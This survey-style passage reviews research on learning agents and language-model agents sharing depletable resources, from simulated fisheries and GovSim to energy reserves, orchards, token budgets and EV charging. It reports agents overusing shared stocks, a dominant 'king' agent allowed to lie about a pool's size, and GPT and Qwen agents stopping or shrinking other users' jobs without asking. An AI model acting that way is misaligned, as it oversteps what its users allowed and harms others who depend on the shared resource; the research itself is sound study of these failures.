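Partial collapse can be nearly as bad as complete collapse. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) describes a stock with two tipping points. Fertility drops when the stock falls below the lower point and recovers only once the stock rises above the higher one. Fishers who take slightly too much then have to give up much more than that excess to restore fertility.

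Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this problem is left out of nearly all learning theory, which assumes that an agent can recover from any error and so can try everything. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, an agent faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot know in advance which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

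Some researchers avoid this problem by judging an agent only on how well it does from its present position. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, because no action could improve its situation. By the same standard, a fishing fleet that has emptied its lake behaves optimally if it stays in port, because there are no fish left to catch.

Few experiments have agents share a resource in a world that never resets. The closest is *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023), which ran thousands of agents for a million steps in a large world with orchard-like regrowth. The agents evolve instead of learning from rewards. Those that eat enough reproduce, with small random changes to the offspring's neural network, and those that run out of energy die.

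In the run that Hamon and colleagues analyse most closely, the population grew until it had eaten almost everything. After that, some agents began to stay beside a patch and eat sparingly while it spread. When the researchers tested 50 of the survivors on their own, nine ate more cautiously where food was plentiful than where it was scarce, and kept a growing patch as a food reserve. When the researchers let the agents reproduce during the test, consumption rose at first and then slowed again.

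This shows that restraint can emerge without resets, but three of the five runs collapsed after several generations, even though the researchers had adjusted the settings to find a stable world. Their world may also have been easier to sustain than a fishery. A little food appeared spontaneously, so an empty patch could regrow, and hungry agents died, which reduced consumption.

Learning is also harder without resets. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach for targets. A standard algorithm learned the task when the arm returned to its starting position every 50 steps. Without those returns, it failed or learned much more slowly in most of ten runs, often because the arm got stuck at the end of its range. The resets moved only the robot, so the result concerns the speed of learning, not damage.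 Farrahi and Mahmood recovered much of the lost performance by making the agent act more randomly whenever it stopped improving. Automatically increasing randomness in this way could be dangerous on a fishing boat.

### Learners in a simulated fishery

The orchard's growth rule is crude. Danassis and colleagues instead used the fishery rule from the first lake example, with 2 to 64 boats, each run by an agent. Each agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, and a given effort catches less as the fish become scarcer. The agent observes only its own last effort and catch, not how many fish are left or what the others are doing.

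Let K again be the level at which the unfished stock settles. If all N boats fish at full effort, they take a share N/(2K) of the fish in every period. When few fish remain, the stock multiplies by about e^r per period, so it survives full effort only if

(1 − N/(2K)) · e^r > 1.

When r is 1, the boats must take less than about 63% each period, so K has to be above 0.79N. If K is 0.5N or less, full effort empties the sea at once. For 64 boats, the two thresholds are about 51 and 32 units of fish. Danassis and colleagues warn that below the lower threshold "exploration can have catastrophic effects", because the boats may destroy the stock just by trying out high effort together while they are still learning.

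The boats learned with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In the larger fleets, of 32 and 64 boats, they avoided depletion only in waters so rich that even full effort could not exhaust them. Danassis and colleagues then let every boat see a common signal, an arbitrary number that cycled like the days of the week. Although the signal carried no information about the fish and each boat still pursued only its own catch, the range of conditions in which the fishery survived grew by 46% on average.

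The boats used the signal to take turns. In one group of four, boats 1 and 3 fished on the signal's first and third values, and boats 2 and 4 fished on the others. In a group of two with three signal values, each boat had its own turn and both rested on the third value, which gave the fish time to recover. The total catch rose by an average of 258% across all the settings, but much of that increase came from cases in which boats without the signal had emptied the sea early.

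This result is encouraging because real boats could use the calendar as their shared signal. But the simulated boats needed up to 5,000 episodes to learn their conventions, and each episode started with a full stock and lasted up to 500 periods. The method therefore moves the risk of exhausting the stock during learning into the simulator without removing it. The result also depended on the learning algorithm. With DDPG, another common algorithm, Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable policy under any conditions, with or without the signal.

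Bharadwaj and colleagues tested learning agents on the doubling lake from the previous section, in which five users share 100 tonnes. Every month each agent asks for one of eight amounts between 0 and 50 tonnes. After a million months of training, ordinary Q-learners asked for 48 tonnes each and emptied the lake in the first month, so each got 20 tonnes. If they had each asked for 10 tonnes a month, they would have caught 120 tonnes each over the year.

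The agents' discount factor was 0.9 per month, above the 5/6 threshold for restraint among five users. They were therefore patient enough for a restrained equilibrium to exist, but they still ended up in the ruinous one. The way they explored probably contributed a lot to this. Half of each agent's actions during training were random, and a random request averages 21 tonnes. Even if the other four agents chose 10 tonnes whenever they weren't acting randomly, together they would request about 62 tonnes in an average month. An agent that held back would have saved few fish and learned that holding back wasn't worthwhile.

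In Kant-Q, the method Bharadwaj and colleagues propose, an agent updates its estimates only after months in which every agent happened to choose the same amount. It therefore learns what happens if everyone takes 10 tonnes or everyone takes 20, but never what it could gain by taking more than the others. With up to 200 agents and a lake scaled to match, every agent settled on 10 tonnes and the fish lasted the full year.

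Agents rarely make the same choice by accident, so this worked only when they explored in step, using a shared sequence of random numbers. When they explored independently, five agents kept fish in the lake for an average of 5.4 months, and 200 agents emptied it in the first month. Exploring in step is also very destructive. Four of the eight amounts are 20 tonnes or more, so the first joint experiment on a full lake has a 50% chance of taking every fish. Training continues only because the simulation restarts with a new stock.

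### Keeping the experiments away from the fish

Training agents in a simulator means that their mistakes waste computing time rather than deplete a real resource. Fisheries scientists already work this way. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024), a learning agent sets a yearly quota for a simulated fish population. It receives only imperfect measurements of the total stock and the average weight of a fish.

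A second option is for the agent to learn from records of past seasons instead of experimenting. The learning itself is safe, but the agent then has to guess what would happen at catches or stock levels that nobody has recorded, including those near collapse.

The operator can also freeze the policy before using it, so that the agent stops learning and stops acting at random. But freezing a bad policy does not improve it. If the operator froze the agents at the end of training, Caftory's PPO agents would still strip the orchard, and the Q-learners would still empty the lake in a month.

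A fishery may not need a learning agent to manage it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a simulated fishery with logistic growth to compare several learning methods with a fixed rule that always takes half the maximum sustainable yield. The rule gives up some catch, but it doesn't collapse the stock. In the same simulation, an agent that maximises each period's profit takes one and a half times what the fishery can sustain.

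Some risk remains after these precautions because simulators are never exactly right. In the logistic lake with K at 100 tonnes, an agent trained in a simulator with a growth rate of 0.4 would learn that it can sustainably catch 10 tonnes a year at a stock of 50. If the true rate is 0.3, regrowth can replace at most 7.5 tonnes a year. If the agent keeps catching 10, the stock falls to 45 tonnes after two years, a drop that a rough survey could easily miss, and the lake is empty in the thirteenth year. An agent that lowers its catch as the stock falls would avoid this, if its training included such cases and its measurements are good.

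Operators may also want their agents to keep learning after deployment because simulators are inaccurate. The agents' random exploration then affects the real stock. If twelve agents each act at random one time in ten, as Perolat's did late in training, at least one of them does so in 72% of steps. But an agent that sets a yearly catch can learn from only one decision a year, and methods that need a million steps would hardly change its behaviour in a decade. The concern is more serious where agents act every few minutes.

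Plaut and colleagues offer a partial solution for this kind of learning. Their agent can ask a mentor, such as an experienced person, what to do when a situation is unlike any it has met before. They prove that the average gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's shrinks towards zero over time, and that the agent asks less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent and the environment never resets. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. This is reasonable for much of fishing but doubtful near a tipping point, where two fish stocks of almost the same size can have very different futures.

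An agent without a mentor could decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent with that option and argues against the usual optimism about untried actions, which assumes that later gains will make up for early mistakes. Abstaining is a safeguard for a surgical robot, but a fishing boat that stays in port protects the fish only if other boats don't catch them instead.

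Rival firms are the hardest part to simulate. Each company can train its agents against copies of themselves or against guesses about the competition, but agents from different companies may first meet on the real resource. Danassis's boats could take turns because they had learned the convention together. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a Kant-Q agent neither detects nor punishes an agent that follows a different rule, and that agents from different developers may not use the same algorithm. If the companies' agents then keep adapting to one another, they will be learning on the real stock, as the agents in these experiments did in simulation. Collapse was common in those simulations, but each new episode restored the fish stock.

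## Language-model agents in charge of a shared stock

Language-model agents are usually fully trained before they start work, so whether they exhaust a shared stock depends on how they treat it from the first day. Researchers have mostly tested this by having several copies of the same model share a simulated resource and measuring how long it lasts.

### GovSim

The best-known test is GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Its fishery is the doubling lake with five users, except that the fish never recover if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. Every month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what the others took, and then discuss the results in ordinary language. A run lasts twelve months unless the stock collapses first.

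Two more scenarios apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river. The researchers worded the instructions to encourage neither greed nor restraint.

The researchers tested 15 models, with five runs per scenario. In the main results, only five models ever kept a resource going for the full year. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%), followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Most of the others emptied the lake in the first month or soon after.

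Emptying the lake at once gives each agent only a sixth of what it would get from a year of safe catches, so poor planning probably explains more of the overfishing than greed does. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models couldn't work out how their catches would affect the group over the following months. Models also did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, although the numbers are identical, perhaps because the fishery involves a single quantity while the pasture involves both grass and sheep.

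Even the best groups were easily disrupted. In a further test, four GPT-4o agents ran each resource for three months before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and knew nothing of the others' agreements. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch over the year roughly halved. In one run the group persuaded the newcomer to take less, but agents that work for rival companies would often meet such newcomers.

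### Conversation, hints and wording

Letting the agents talk to each other cut overuse by 21%, and 62% of what they said was negotiation. The resources also lasted significantly longer when Piatti and colleagues added a hint to the prompt asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a moral test known as universalization.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated parts of the experiment and added newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Large models could sustain the resource with or without the hint, while small ones failed without it. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in a second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study*, found that the improvement came mainly from the numbers in the hint and owed little to the moral principle. Prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.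 The weaker models apparently needed the calculation done for them. In a real fishery, nobody knows the safe catch precisely enough to write such a useful hint.

Newer models can still exhaust a shared resource quickly if they can't talk. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without conversation, using five copies of Qwen3.5-35B and 50 runs per scenario. The resources lasted just over three months on average (26.5% of the year). The researchers attribute this to identical agents reasoning identically. If each expects the others to harvest, each has a reason to harvest first. Asking the agents to predict one another didn't reliably help, and the resources lasted between 16% and 47% of the year, depending on the method.

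A different prompt worked much better. It made each agent ask whether the resource was something to divide, and then take the share that went with its own label, A0 to A4. The resources then lasted an average of 85.2% of the year. When the researchers removed the prompt's statement that all the agents were drawing on the same pool, the agents tended to divide up the entire stock instead of the part that would grow back, and the average fell to 58.1%.

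Prompt wording unrelated to fishing can also affect how well agents manage a shared stock. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told GovSim agents at the start whether they liked, trusted or deferred to each other. In ten of twelve comparisons among groups of three, friendly agents clearly managed the resource better than hostile ones. But compared with prompts that did not mention relations, friendly prompts helped some models, made others worse in some set-ups, and hardly affected GPT-4.1. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave under another.

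### A shared energy reserve

In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published an experiment that shows more exactly when such agents overuse a stock. In it, four copies of one model each manage the electricity of one user, who has a surplus by day and a shortage by night. All four can draw on a common reserve. They can't communicate or see what the others give or take.

Each user needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has 7.25 kWh to spare from the day. The user's agent can store this surplus in a private battery or give it to the reserve. That leaves a gap of 2.75 kWh per user, or 11 kWh a day for the group. An agent can close its user's gap by drawing on the reserve or switching off some appliances. If the reserve falls short, the public grid supplies the rest, which is expensive.

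The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and regrows by the same logistic rule as the lake, so regrowth peaks when the reserve is half full, at 30 kWh, which is also where it starts. Heavy use wears down its capacity. In the main series, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand fixed and changed only the growth rate, so demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak regrowth. In the two scarcer conditions, the users can't meet their full demand indefinitely, but they don't need to give up much. At 1.2, the four users could hold the reserve steady by switching off about 1.8 kWh a day in total.

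In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasted. They mentioned that the reserve was finite and shared, and that drawing it down heavily could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but they didn't ask the agents to preserve it. The agents didn't know that each run would last 24 days. The researchers tested three models under six conditions, with ten runs for each combination, for a total of 180 runs.

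The table gives the average shortfall below half full in the four main conditions. A value of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Demand as a multiple of peak regrowth | Peak regrowth (kWh a day) | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
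| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The reserve held as long as regrowth could cover demand, so the agents weren't simply taking all they could. When demand exceeded regrowth, every model overdrew the reserve. At 1.2, 29 of the 30 runs with low reasoning effort emptied it, on average around day 14 for Grok, day 17 for Gemini and day 20 for GPT. An empty reserve can't regrow, and no group restored it. More than 93% of the fallback electricity came in the second half of the run, so the agents were maintaining their current supply by reducing what they would have a week or two later.

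A small excess in demand was enough to cause shortfalls. In the first twelve days, the GPT agents' requests averaged only 4% more than peak regrowth. Once the reserve drops below half, it regrows more slowly, so the same requests deplete it faster. Slow regrowth wasn't the underlying cause, though. When the researchers restored fast regrowth and raised demand to keep the ratio at 1.2, the shortfalls were even larger, at 0.63 to 0.72.

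To find out whether the agents could have avoided this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what two kinds of ideal user would do. A social planner, an imagined controller who chooses for all four users to maximise their total benefit, kept the reserve at or above half in every condition. Four selfish users, who each cared only about their own supply, also kept the reserve intact, provided that their daily discount factor was at least 0.94. The language models' results resembled those of selfish users with a factor between about 0.90 and 0.92.

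Even completely selfish users would have preserved the reserve at a daily discount factor of 0.95, which makes electricity a month from now count for only about a fifth as much as electricity today. Self-interest alone therefore can't explain what the models did, and they also acted as though the following weeks hardly mattered.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each have caused the reserve's decline, so the decline alone doesn't establish what went on inside the models. The set-up may also have contributed, because each prompt described only the current day. An agent that found 20 kWh in the reserve had no record that it had held 30 kWh the week before. An agent with a simple log might do better.

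More reasoning had mixed effects. With high reasoning effort, which lets a model work through a problem at greater length before it answers, Gemini's shortfall at 1.2 dropped from 0.46 to 0.10. GPT's rose slightly to 0.46 and Grok's stayed at 0.58, but neither change was statistically significant. Even Gemini's reserve fell below the half-full level. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives further reason to doubt that reasoning solves the problem. It found that reasoning models tended to free-ride in public goods games, where everyone benefits from a fund whether or not they pay into it.

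The researchers limit their conclusion to this protocol: three models, groups of identical agents, one prompt and 24 days. Their ideal users follow fixed rules, and the selfish equilibrium is only approximate. The reserve regrows from what is left in it, as a fish stock does but real energy storage doesn't, so the experiment provides little evidence about actual power systems. It is still the most informative test so far of how agents treat a regrowing stock, because it includes conditions where restraint is unnecessary and a calculation of what restraint would have achieved.

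### When users copy whoever earns most

Both experiments had a handful of agents share one stock. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted much larger groups, which would be expensive if a model had to make every decision. So they asked each model to describe a strategy once, in words, and then translate it into a program that plays the whole game. A developer can also read the program and reject it before anyone uses it.

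The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini. For each of three games, every model wrote 512 strategies for a user who wanted it to serve the group and 512 for a user who wanted it to be selfish. In one game, players share a stock for 20 rounds. In each round, each of the n players takes either 1/(2n) of the stock or twice as much. If everyone takes the smaller amount, half remains and the stock regrows completely, but if everyone takes the larger amount, nothing is left. Under these rules, the stock dwindles towards zero if a third or more of the players always take the larger amount.

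As in the fish war, players in larger groups have less reason to hold back. One player taking double lowers the next round's stock by about 16% when four players share a full stock, but by less than 1% when 64 players do.

Gemini's strategies did well with four players, whatever the mix of selfish and group-minded strategies, but with 64 players they achieved only half of the possible welfare even when all were group-minded. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies kept welfare high in groups of every size up to 256, but groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew.

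Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and either a group-minded or a selfish instruction. After several games, each user compared earnings with a random other user and tended to copy that user if they had done better. The researchers repeated this for 2,000 generations. When users played the stock game in groups of four, 56% ended up group-minded and the population achieved 91% of the possible welfare. In groups of 64, only 19% ended up group-minded and the population achieved 15% of the possible welfare.

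Small groups probably did better because some of them, by chance, contained only group-minded users, who earned so much that others copied them. A group of 64 almost never contains only group-minded users. Its selfish users do better than their group-minded neighbours, so selfishness spreads even as everyone gets poorer.

This differs from the failures in GovSim because no agent has to miscalculate. The agents do what their users ask, and the users choose whatever seems profitable. Better models wouldn't obviously help, and might make selfish instructions more effective. But the simulation assumes that users can see each other's earnings and switch freely, and it leaves out communication and rules that limit use. Willis and colleagues read their results as signs of risk and don't claim to predict what a real deployment would do.

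### Rules that the agents write themselves

The communities Ostrom studied protected their resources with rules they made themselves. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let language-model agents make their own rules too, in a version of the GovSim fishery. After fishing each month, the agents could propose laws, such as a catch limit or a fine, written as short computer programs. Software tested each law on a copy of the simulation and reported its effects. If a majority of the agents then voted for the law, it applied in every later month.

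Each agent also had to eat 7 units of fish a month, and any agent that fell short and had no savings was permanently out of the game. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, each five times in every condition.

When the lake could yield 50 units a month and the agents needed 35, groups without laws got through the year with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs, compared with 75% for groups with laws. The difference is encouraging, but it is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for having made six such comparisons. The 52.5% rate is notably low, given that these models are one or two years newer than GPT-4o and the lake could yield more than the agents needed.

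Rehm also tested lakes whose capacity shrank over the year, until the sustainable catch was only 32.5 or 28 units a month. In these lakes, laws made almost no difference, and at most 5% of groups avoided starvation. At most a quarter of groups had any agents left at the end of the year, although 28 units a month is enough for four agents.

The agents often proposed a solution, which was to expel members so that there were fewer to feed, but they almost always voted it down. Laws whose preview named someone to expel made up 16.9% of all proposals, and only 1.6% of those passed.

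The way the ballot presented an expulsion strongly affected the vote. Rehm took one law and varied only its timing and effect. Voters approved it 8% of the time when it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the voters in the delayed case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most of them knew what they were voting on. A group of agents may therefore adopt or reject the same rule depending on how its designers lay out the ballot, which makes self-government an unreliable safeguard for a real stock.

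In the harshest lake, extended reasoning raised the share of groups that avoided starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, and the agents overfished less. All eleven successful groups had reduced their membership. A common fund of 100 units raised the share to the same 27.5%, but ten of its eleven successful groups kept all five members. The fund only fed the agents through the shortage, and they overfished about as much as before.

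### Unequal power

The agents in these tests all have the same rights, which is rare among real users. A farm upstream takes its water before the farms below it, and a large trawler can catch as much as a dozen small boats. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment on human groups to test what happens when one agent has more power than the rest.

Four agents share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds. Whatever they leave each round doubles, up to the original $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In the first version, the agents are equals and each may take up to $30 a round. In the second, one agent is a "boss" who has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also moves last and may take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it.

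Groups of equals mostly did well. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o kept the pool going in all five of their runs, and so did the much smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o failed nearly half the time in GovSim, but Borah's game rewards restraint more directly. Agents earn a third of what they take plus a quarter of whatever remains in the pool. An agent that takes another $3 gains $1 but immediately loses 75 cents of its share in the remainder, so it comes out only 25 cents ahead. The group earns most if nobody takes anything. Fishers don't get paid for fish they leave in the water, so these results are weak evidence about how agents would manage a fishery.

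Comparing equal and unequal groups is more useful, because the payoffs are the same in both. Across eleven models, the survival rate fell by 34.5% with a boss, by 72.7% with a king and by 87.3% with a king who could lie. The pool collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took more.

GPT-5's groups survived every run with a boss and none with a king. Under a king, their pool lasted fewer than four rounds on average. Groups of the older GPT-4o survived every run with an honest king. In the surviving runs that Borah shows in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round and then took a large share. The agents knew how many rounds remained, so the kings may have held back at least partly because there were more rounds to come. Real fisheries have no announced last round, but a company that plans to sell its boats next year is in a similar position.

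Borah also tested whether the models understood the game. GPT-4o mini answered every question about the sustainable amount correctly, yet its pools collapsed in the first round under an honest king. The reasoning model o4-mini spotted every false announcement in the quiz, but its pools lasted only 1.2 rounds on average when the king could lie. In 2024, poor planning was a plausible explanation for most failures, but these models could do the arithmetic, and an agent with enough power still emptied the pool.

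### The strongest models of 2026

Most of these experiments used small or superseded models, because long simulations with many agents are expensive. The problem persists in newer models, at least in the orchard game.

*OpenSocialJax* (October 2026) tested recent models in a version of the orchard in which nothing can regrow after the agents eat the last apple. Two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, stripped the orchard early in every trial, as did open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families. The orchard lasted no longer in later trials, even though the agents had experience of earlier ones. The agents earned about as much as a baseline that harvests greedily.

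Claude Opus 5.5 did much better. It worked out that it should wait for apples to regrow, and its orchards stayed productive for much longer. Its agents earned more than any other model's and shared the harvest fairly evenly, but they still exhausted the orchard before each trial ended.

In a companion game, the agents have to keep cleaning a shared environment. The GPT-6, Qwen and DeepSeek agents cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result. The Opus 5.5 agents kept their returns high, but their participation in cleaning also declined. Experience within a deployment can evidently make cooperation worse even if the underlying model doesn't change.

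One Claude model's better record does not prove that Claude models understand shared resources in general. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents drew supplies from a common store. The instructions described a commons problem, but the simulation didn't contain one. The store met every request in full and could not collapse, and its level did not affect anyone's payoff. The only danger was taking too little to stay solvent. The Claude agents took as little as possible for the sake of the group and went bankrupt.

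These agents followed the story in their instructions and ignored the actual payoffs. If models show restraint mainly when a task reads like a tragedy of the commons, tests built around a lake with five fishers will make them look safer than they are. An agent told to secure one company's water supply may never be given that story. The Opus 5.5 agents in the orchard seem to have had a better basis for restraint, since they worked out from the game itself that apples need time to grow back, but they still ended every trial with bare trees.

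## Automated users of power networks and web servers

Unlike the lakes, orchards and reserves in the experiments so far, much of what programs share today doesn't regrow from whatever its users leave. Programs already compete for web servers, computing budgets and electricity networks, often with nobody watching, so these systems give some idea of how automated users behave outside a simulation. But the harm there is mostly congestion, which is different from depletion and usually milder.

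### Congestion and depletion

Suppose a street's cable can carry 100 kilowatts (kW), and one evening the houses try to draw 130 kW. The voltage sags, or a fuse blows. If the houses spread out their use the next evening, the cable can carry 100 kW as before. The harm depends only on how much everyone draws at the same moment, whereas the harm from fishing a lake also depends on past catches.

Users of a cable can therefore learn from their mistakes in a way that fishers can't, because the cable's full capacity is available again every evening, much as Perolat's agents started every episode with a full orchard.

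In one respect, though, congestion is harder to avoid than overfishing. A patient skipper has some reason to leave fish in the water even if the other boats never hold back in return, because some of those fish will still be there next season. Using less electricity tonight doesn't increase the cable's capacity tomorrow, so patience gives a selfish user a reason to hold back only if the others will do the same in return.

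The distinction isn't exact. Overloading heats the transformer that lowers the voltage for a neighbourhood, which shortens the transformer's life and can destroy it. Even an hour-long blackout can do lasting harm, for instance to someone who relies on medical equipment at home. Some energy systems also hold a stock, such as a battery or a reservoir, but these refill from outside, unlike the shared reserve in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

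### Websites and shared computing budgets

AI companies collect training material with web crawlers, which are programs that download pages in bulk. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, complained that such crawlers were straining its servers. People mostly read popular pages, and a site can keep copies of those ready to send. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which take more work to serve. The servers recover once the crawlers slow down, and no articles are lost. Any lasting damage would be indirect, for example if the extra cost forced a small site to close or to put its pages behind a login.

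Language-model agents have also begun to share computing resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared two ways of serving several people who need the same thing. Either a single agent, called the coordinator, acts for everyone, or each person has their own agent and the agents can message each other.

The setting closest to a common-pool resource is an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to measure model usage. Between 4 and 16 researchers share the budget, which never covers everything they want. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that would need 288 million tokens, but the budget is only 100 million. Their agents know the deadlines and what depends on each job, but not the exact values that the experimenters use to score the finished work.

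Two other settings have a similar structure. In the release queue, four programmers want their fixes tested and merged before a deadline, but they share one or two test machines. In the clinic, the calendar is full, so an agent can book an urgent patient only by moving a routine one. The table gives average results for two Claude models.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
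|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished jobs, % of the optimum | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue: value of merged fixes, % of the best plan | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked, % | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth setting, agents place a group food order or book a shared trip, and one user has a special request. The coordinator met that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

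Some of the failure looked like agents with different users taking too many tokens. Teams spent much of the budget on jobs that never finished, and this was the factor most strongly associated with the low scores of larger teams. But many agents also did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, compared with only 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen.

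The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while the Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so, as with the beam in the orchard, the group benefited from behaviour that few users would welcome.

Messages helped with the token budget, where teams that couldn't communicate reached only 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages. In the group orders, messages often came too late. The agent that placed the order was sent the special request in at least 94% of runs, but could see it when ordering in only 47% to 67%.

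Fairly simple changes removed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues gave the token-budget teams a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Claude teams of four and eight users then beat the coordinator. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, which was also above the coordinator. For the group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with a check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73.1% of them, compared with 45.5% in a plain rerun.

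This makes the experiment weak evidence for a tragedy of the commons. In Hardin's pasture, a herdsman adds an animal even when he understands the situation perfectly. These agents mostly failed because nobody set priorities or because they didn't act on what they had heard, and better organisation fixed much of this. Unlike colleagues who share a budget, rival companies that share a network usually can't appoint a lead unless somebody has authority over the network itself.

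### Two households and one price

Electricity costs more when everyone uses it at once, because grid operators have to use more expensive power stations. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, use two households to show why selfish scheduling doesn't prevent this. Each household has one appliance that draws 5 kW for ten hours, and both prefer the same starting time. In their hypothetical market, a kilowatt-hour costs $5 when total demand is 5 kW or less and $10 when it is higher. Each hour of delay costs a household $30 in inconvenience.

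If household A starts at the preferred time, the costs depend on B as follows.

| When B starts | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the preferred time | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| One hour later | $475 | $505 | $980 |
| Ten hours later | $250 | $550 | $800 |

Each hour that B waits saves each household $25 in electricity, but B alone bears the $30 cost of the inconvenience. B and A therefore both stay at the preferred time, and together they pay $1,000 when they could have paid $800.

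Over many days, the households could take turns, and each would then pay an average of $400 a day instead of $500. The household that moves first loses $50 on the first day but gains $250 on the second, when the other one moves. If each does what the other did the day before, the turns continue. Under the general condition that Perera and colleagues derive, taking turns is worthwhile for any household with a daily discount factor above 0.2, meaning one that values a dollar tomorrow at more than 20 cents today. But starting together every day is also an equilibrium, so households that could take turns may never do so.

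Perera and colleagues also trained learning agents on a fuller version of the game, in which a household has several appliances and the prices change from day to day. Each agent saw the day's price table and learned to lower its own household's costs. In the group of six, the highest cost over 130 test days was more than double the highest cost under a central schedule that minimised the total. Selfishness may not explain all of this, because the agents could also have scheduled badly even for their own households. The researchers turned to the simple two-player game partly because noisy learning makes the full version hard to interpret.

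Their remedy is to add a bonus to an agent's reward after it accepts a cost that lowered prices for others, provided that its own costs and everyone's costs were both lower than usual. The agent needs to know only the total demand and the price, so households don't have to reveal when they wash or cook. In a mathematical model of large populations, where users gradually switch to whatever strategy does better, the bonus led even impatient users who otherwise kept clashing to take turns, and it cut their costs by about 25%.

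Not everyone would buy such an agent, so Perera and colleagues also modelled a case in which only one of two populations had the bonus. Both populations paid less than they would have if neither had it. At low discount factors, however, the non-adopters gained more, because the adopters were more likely to move first and give up their preferred time.

Adopters didn't lose by going first, which is encouraging for cooperative agents. But in this model, every encounter has an adopter on one side. A single cooperative appliance among thousands of ordinary ones would barely affect the price, and its owner would probably get almost nothing in return for the inconvenience.

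### The peak at one in the morning

Automated devices can crowd a network without learning anything. *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial with 96 homes that had electric cars. Most of the researchers work at the University of Strathclyde, but a network company, Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks, led the wider project. An aggregator, a company that manages many small devices together, scheduled each home's charging for the hours when that home's electricity was cheapest, typically 23:30 to 05:30.

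The researchers fed the charging data into simulations of two local networks, one with 120 homes and one with 205, and varied the share of homes with an electric car from 10% to 80%. With few cars, the charging spread out over the night and did no harm. From about 20%, a new peak in demand formed around 01:00, and at about 30% it exceeded the traditional evening peak.

That threshold was the same in both networks, regardless of the transformer's size or where the cars were on the network. Across all levels of ownership, the night peak reached at most 2.4 times the evening peak in the most heavily loaded network and 4 times in the others. The voltage also dipped at night as more homes charged cars.

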